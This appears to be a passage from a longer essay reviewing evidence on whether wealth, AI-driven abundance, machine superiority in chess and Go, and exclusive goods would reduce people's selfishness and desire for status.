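A self-driving car that gives way only to considerate drivers would be most useful if some people drive much more selfishly than others. Piff, Stancato and colleagues (2012) claimed in *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* that people in expensive cars drive more selfishly. If they were right, and wealth itself is the cause, AI could make people behave worse by making everyone rich.

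### Whether the rich are more selfish

At a crossroads with stop signs on all sides, Piff's observers graded 274 cars from 1 to 5 by make, age and appearance, and noted which drivers went before their turn. About 12% did, and drivers of high-grade cars did so most often. At a pedestrian crossing, 35% of 152 drivers failed to stop for a member of the research team who was waiting to cross. Drivers of higher-grade cars were again less likely to stop, although only five of the cars at the crossing had the lowest grade.

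In a laboratory study, participants compared themselves with people at the very top or the very bottom of society. The experimenter then showed them a jar of sweets, supposedly meant for children nearby, and said they could take some. Those who had compared themselves with the bottom, and so felt higher in status, took 1.17 sweets on average, while the others took 0.60. In other studies, people of higher class also viewed greed more favourably, which Piff and colleagues thought partly explained their conduct.

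Other researchers have mostly failed to repeat these results. In *Social status and unethical behavior*, Jung, Smeets and colleagues (2023) repeated both traffic studies, following a plan fixed in advance, and found no sign that people of higher status drove more selfishly. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2017) repeated the work on greed in *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed on socioeconomic status*. FORRT's atlas of replications lists that attempt as mixed and two others as failures, in its entry *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*. In *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class*, Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015) had already tested whether people of higher class behave less prosocially, using several countries and measures of class, and never found that they did.

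In the largest replication, *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries*, Batruch, Sommet and Autin (2025) tested 35 claims, including one from Piff's paper, on 33,536 people. To test Piff's claim, they asked participants to imagine hiring someone for a job that would soon disappear, and to say how likely they were to admit this to a candidate who wanted long-term work. People of higher class were slightly less likely to deceive the candidate in the United States, France and India, but there was no clear difference in Switzerland. In the same three countries, people of higher class were also more narcissistic and felt more entitled to special treatment. Apparently people can think they deserve more than others without being more willing to lie to get it, at least in an imagined negotiation.

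A meta-analysis published in *Psychological Bulletin* in 2025 pooled 1,106 results from 471 studies with 2.34 million participants, according to Wu (2025) in *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial*. The average correlation between class and prosocial behaviour was 0.065. At that correlation, about 52 of every 100 people in the upper half by class would also be in the upper half by helpfulness, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. The table combines figures from Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*, and from the study's *Supplemental Material for Social Class and Prosociality*.

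| What the studies measured | Correlation with class |
|---|---|
| Everything together | 0.065 |
| Intentions to help | 0.039 |
| Actual behaviour | 0.079 |
| Behaviour that participants or others reported | 0.104 |
| Behaviour that researchers observed | 0.016 |
| Helping in public | 0.065 |
| Helping in private | 0.016 |

When researchers observed people's behaviour, the link was too small to distinguish from zero. Richer people may describe themselves too favourably. But much of this observation happens in laboratories, which may miss the kinds of giving that money makes easier.

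The difference between public and private helping suggests that some rich people give to be admired, though Wu notes that only a few studies examined this difference. Batruch and colleagues tested the idea by having people share lottery tickets either publicly or privately, and found that whether they shared publicly did not affect the link between class and generosity.

Having more money can also make good conduct easier without changing anyone's motives. James Andreoni and colleagues deliberately misdelivered letters to rich and poor Dutch households, and the rich ones returned more of them. *Experimental evidence of the effect of financial incentives and detection on dishonesty* nevertheless describes the result as no difference in ethical behaviour. This seems to be because, in an early version of Andreoni's study, the gap disappeared once his team allowed for the pressures of being poor.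 Someone worrying about the rent may forget to post a stranger's letter. If so, AI could get more letters returned by making poor people richer, even if they cared no more about strangers than before.

### When everyone grows richer

Comparing rich and poor people in one society can't show what happens when everyone's income rises, because rich people have both more money and higher rank. Suppose a dentist earns $120,000, a cleaner earns $30,000, and the dentist gives a larger share to charity. If she gives more because she has plenty, doubling everyone's income should make both of them more generous. But if she gives more because people expect it of the best-paid person in town, it would change nothing, since she would still be the best paid. Piff's study of the sweets raised people's sense of rank without giving them any money, so even if the result held up, we would learn little from it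 about general prosperity. Generosity could also raise income, if patients recommend a kind dentist to their friends.

Larger surveys have the same problem. Vanags, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *Greater income and financial well-being are associated with higher prosocial preferences*, analysed answers from 80,337 people in 76 countries. People with higher incomes were more likely to say they had given money, volunteered or helped a stranger. The link with giving money held in 52 of the 57 countries with data. But these are mostly comparisons between people in the same country, and they rely on self-reports.

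Vanags and colleagues cite research in which people in countries with a higher national income returned lost wallets more often. Income may not be the reason, though, because richer countries also tend to have better schools and less corrupt officials. A country where people return wallets may also become rich partly because its people can trust each other in business.

Studies over time avoid some of these problems. In *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues pooled experiments with games like the prisoner's dilemma and found that cooperation rose between 1956 and 2017. Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam describes the increase as slight and says more than 63,000 people took part.

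*The changes in cooperation among strangers in China* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that cooperation rose between 1999 and 2019 across 254 studies. Cooperation was higher in years when income per head was higher, but also when more people were getting divorced, living alone or using the internet. All these things increased over the same twenty years, so the study can't separate their effects. The year of the study also explained only about 1% of the differences in cooperation. Intelligence test scores rose in both countries for much of the time too, so the results fit Pinker's theory as well as they fit an explanation based on wealth.

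Charity has changed even less. Americans' real income per head has more than doubled since the early 1970s, but their total giving has stayed at about 2% of national income. Ben did the same in the earlier example, giving the same share of his money however rich he became. People might still behave more like Anna at incomes far above any seen so far.

### Whether plenty satisfies the wish for status

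People who give more as they grow richer could still care as much as ever about outranking each other. In 1998, the economist Sara Solnick and the health researcher David Hemenway published a survey in which 257 staff and students at Harvard's School of Public Health chose between pairs of imaginary worlds. One choice, reproduced on the blog Healthcare Economist, was about income. In the first world, you earn $50,000 a year and everyone else earns $25,000. In the second, you earn $100,000 and everyone else earns $200,000. Harvard Magazine reports that 48% preferred the first world, where they earned less but were ahead of everyone else. A popular book quoted on the blog calls this a majority, but it is slightly under half.

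The 48% who chose the higher relative income gave up $50,000 a year and cost everyone else $175,000 each. Few selfish acts would do so much damage, but the money was imaginary and most respondents probably weren't thinking about other people's losses. Some may also have had practical reasons for their choice. Solnick and Hemenway asked people to assume that prices were the same in both worlds, but someone who earns half as much as everyone else would normally struggle to buy a house near a good school. A person could therefore want a high relative income without caring what other people think.

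The survey also asked about other goods. People cared most about how they compared with others in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least about how they compared in holidays. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa* quotes later studies with similar results. In a random sample of Swedes, for instance, income and cars were highly positional, but leisure and car safety were not. This partly supports the argument from plenty, because if AI gives everyone more free time and safer cars, people can enjoy them without having more than others. But even with AI, not everyone can receive more praise than their colleagues.

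All these people lived in rich countries and still cared about rank, which makes it doubtful that the wish for status fades once people have enough. It may even grow as they get richer. Alpaslan Akay and colleagues asked farmers in northern Ethiopia similar questions and found, on average, no concern with relative income. Perhaps people start to care about rank only once they stop worrying about food. But Ethiopian farmers differ from Harvard staff in many other ways. For example, a poor farmer may be glad of a richer neighbour who can lend him grain after a bad harvest.

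Cameron Anderson, John Hildreth and Laura Howland reviewed the psychological evidence in 2015 and concluded that the desire for status is a fundamental motive. They meant that people in very different cultures pursue status, are less healthy and happy without it, and want it at least partly for its own sake. People monitor their standing closely, prefer groups in which they rank higher, and react strongly when someone threatens their position.

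A motive as fundamental as the wish for status need not dominate people's lives. Hunger is also fundamental, but people in rich countries spend little of their day looking for food. However, as Keynes pointed out, growth can satisfy hunger much more easily than the desire for superiority.

Anderson's work gives more support to the hope that people could find status in smaller groups. In 2012, he and other colleagues reported that people's happiness depended more on how respected they were by those they dealt with face to face, such as classmates, than on their income and education. If so, a popular member of a choir may be happier than a rich man whose colleagues dislike him. Making everyone richer would do little for either of them, but more free time might help the rich man find a group that respects him.

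### Chess and Go after the machines

Gawdat expects differences in ability between people to stop mattering once machines far surpass everyone. Chess players have faced stronger machines since Deep Blue's victory, and for well over a decade a program on an ordinary phone has been able to beat any human. Yet Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. Strong machines clearly haven't put people off chess, but the figure doesn't show that they attract people to it, because many of the accounts are idle and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* had drawn in a lot of beginners.

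Spectators still want to watch humans play chess. Programs play much better than humans, but few people follow their matches against each other. Broadcasters use the programs mainly to help commentators, so an amateur at home can see a grandmaster's blunder before the grandmaster does.

Prize money for the world chess title has fallen. Garry Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in 1990. Gukesh Dommaraju and Ding Liren played for $2.5 million in 2024, which was worth less than half as much after inflation. Stronger machines are not necessarily the cause, because prize funds depend heavily on which sponsors and cities bid.

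People still want to win, and machines have given them a new way to cheat for status. Some secretly copy a program's moves in free online chess games, where they can gain only a higher rating. Chess sites close many accounts for this, so Barnett's reader was right that people would ban machines from their contests.

The best example in support of Gawdat is Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players of his generation, who lost 4–1 to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired three years later, explaining that even if he became the best player in the world, there would be an opponent he could not beat. But he was also 36 and in a dispute with South Korea's Go association, which may have contributed to his decision.

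Most other professionals kept playing and learned from the machines. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, and judged their quality with a program stronger than any human. The moves improved markedly after AlphaGo appeared, and players tried more new ideas. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues also found that players improved, and that young players improved more. Weaker professionals gained more than stronger ones, so AI seems to have narrowed the gap in ability, as Gawdat would predict.

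Go players are still ranked against one another, however, and playing like a program has become another way to gain status among them. Fans of Shin Jin-seo, the South Korean who has led the world rankings for most of the 2020s, call him "Shintelligence" because he so often chooses the same moves as a program.

Go has become less popular in South Korea, which is partly why Myongji University decided in 2024 to close its Go department. Young Koreans had been turning to video games long before AlphaGo, so it is hard to know how much AI contributed to the decline.

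Players in the two Go studies were not asked whether they cared less about winning than before. Chess and Go are also easy cases, because nobody depends on a champion's moves as patients depend on a surgeon. No one has tested whether people who are admired for being needed will lose interest in status when machines can replace them, or seek it elsewhere.

### Paying to have what others cannot

People who can't impress anyone with their skill may try to do so with their possessions. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas describes experiments on whether people value things more because others can't have them. He and Kristóf Madarász asked people how much they would pay for a product, and told some of them that a randomly chosen group would have no chance to get it. Learning this roughly doubled what people would pay for the same product.

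The buyers were anonymous, so they couldn't have hoped to impress anyone, and because the exclusion was random, it gave them no clue to the product's quality. Their motive was therefore closer to the desire for superiority that worried Keynes than to a desire for status, which other people have to grant. It poses the same problem for the argument from plenty as the desire for status does, because if robots could supply the product to everyone, it would lose whatever value came from shutting others out.

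Imas and Graelin Mandel then tested whether machine-made goods can satisfy this desire. People bid on art prints that came with different descriptions of how much AI had contributed. They valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many, but an AI-generated print only 21% more. Imas thinks people assume AI could make another copy of anything it makes, whatever the seller promises.

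This suggests that people will still compete over possessions when machines can make almost everything, and that the competition will shift towards things made by people. But the AI prints did gain 21%, so buyers evidently thought they could be somewhat exclusive. Attitudes to AI art may also change. A photographer can print a negative many times, but collectors have learned to pay more for numbered prints from a limited edition, and they could do the same with AI art.

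Imas expects people to spend more of their money on things whose value depends on a person, such as handmade clothes, live performances and personal teaching, as AI makes other goods cheap. He points out that the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth in 2022, but the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. Not all of this spending comes from rivalry, since people can enjoy a restaurant meal without wanting others to have less.

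In a comment on the essay, the economist Philip Trammell objects that today's rich are a bad guide to a future in which everyone is rich. He says the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. He estimates that people are now hundreds of times richer, but says they still spend almost nothing on performers. He thinks this is mostly because inventors came up with other things to buy.

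Trammell is writing about jobs, but someone who compares a dentist with a cleaner to predict what would happen if everyone's income doubled makes the same mistake. New inventions could also make people care more or less about rank. Films and video games give people something to do besides competing with the neighbours, while cars and yachts gave them more to compete over.

### Security and altered minds

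There is much less evidence on whether AI companions could make people secure enough to lose interest in status. Anderson's review is discouraging because it found that status affected people's happiness and behaviour even after accounting for how well others accepted them. Someone who feels loved at home may therefore still mind being the least respected person at work. But the studies it reviewed mostly compared people who had more ordinary friendship with people who had less. Nobody seems to have tested whether several years with a devoted AI companion would make an anxious person less concerned with rank. A proper test would have to give companions to some people and not others, and measure how hard both groups then competed for promotion or admiration.

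Barnett's suggestion that people will redesign their own minds is harder to test, since nobody can yet upload or copy a human mind. The closest evidence comes from drug studies. Gideon Nave and colleagues gave 243 men testosterone gel or a placebo, then asked them to choose between brands of similar quality. The men given testosterone more often preferred the brand with higher status. When the researchers advertised the same product as prestigious, powerful or well made, testosterone made only the prestigious version more attractive. This is one study of a single dose in men, and other teams need to repeat it, but it suggests that changing someone's biology can change how much they want status.

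Practices that aim to weaken the ego don't always do so. Jochen Gebauer and colleagues followed 93 yoga students for 15 weeks and found that they thought more highly of themselves relative to their classmates just after yoga than at other times. That isn't what the teachers of these traditions were hoping for, though thinking well of oneself is different from wanting admiration.

Even if scientists learned to reduce the wish for status safely, people would have to choose the treatment. Someone made miserable by envy might welcome it, but an ambitious politician would probably refuse it and might even want a treatment that strengthened the wish.
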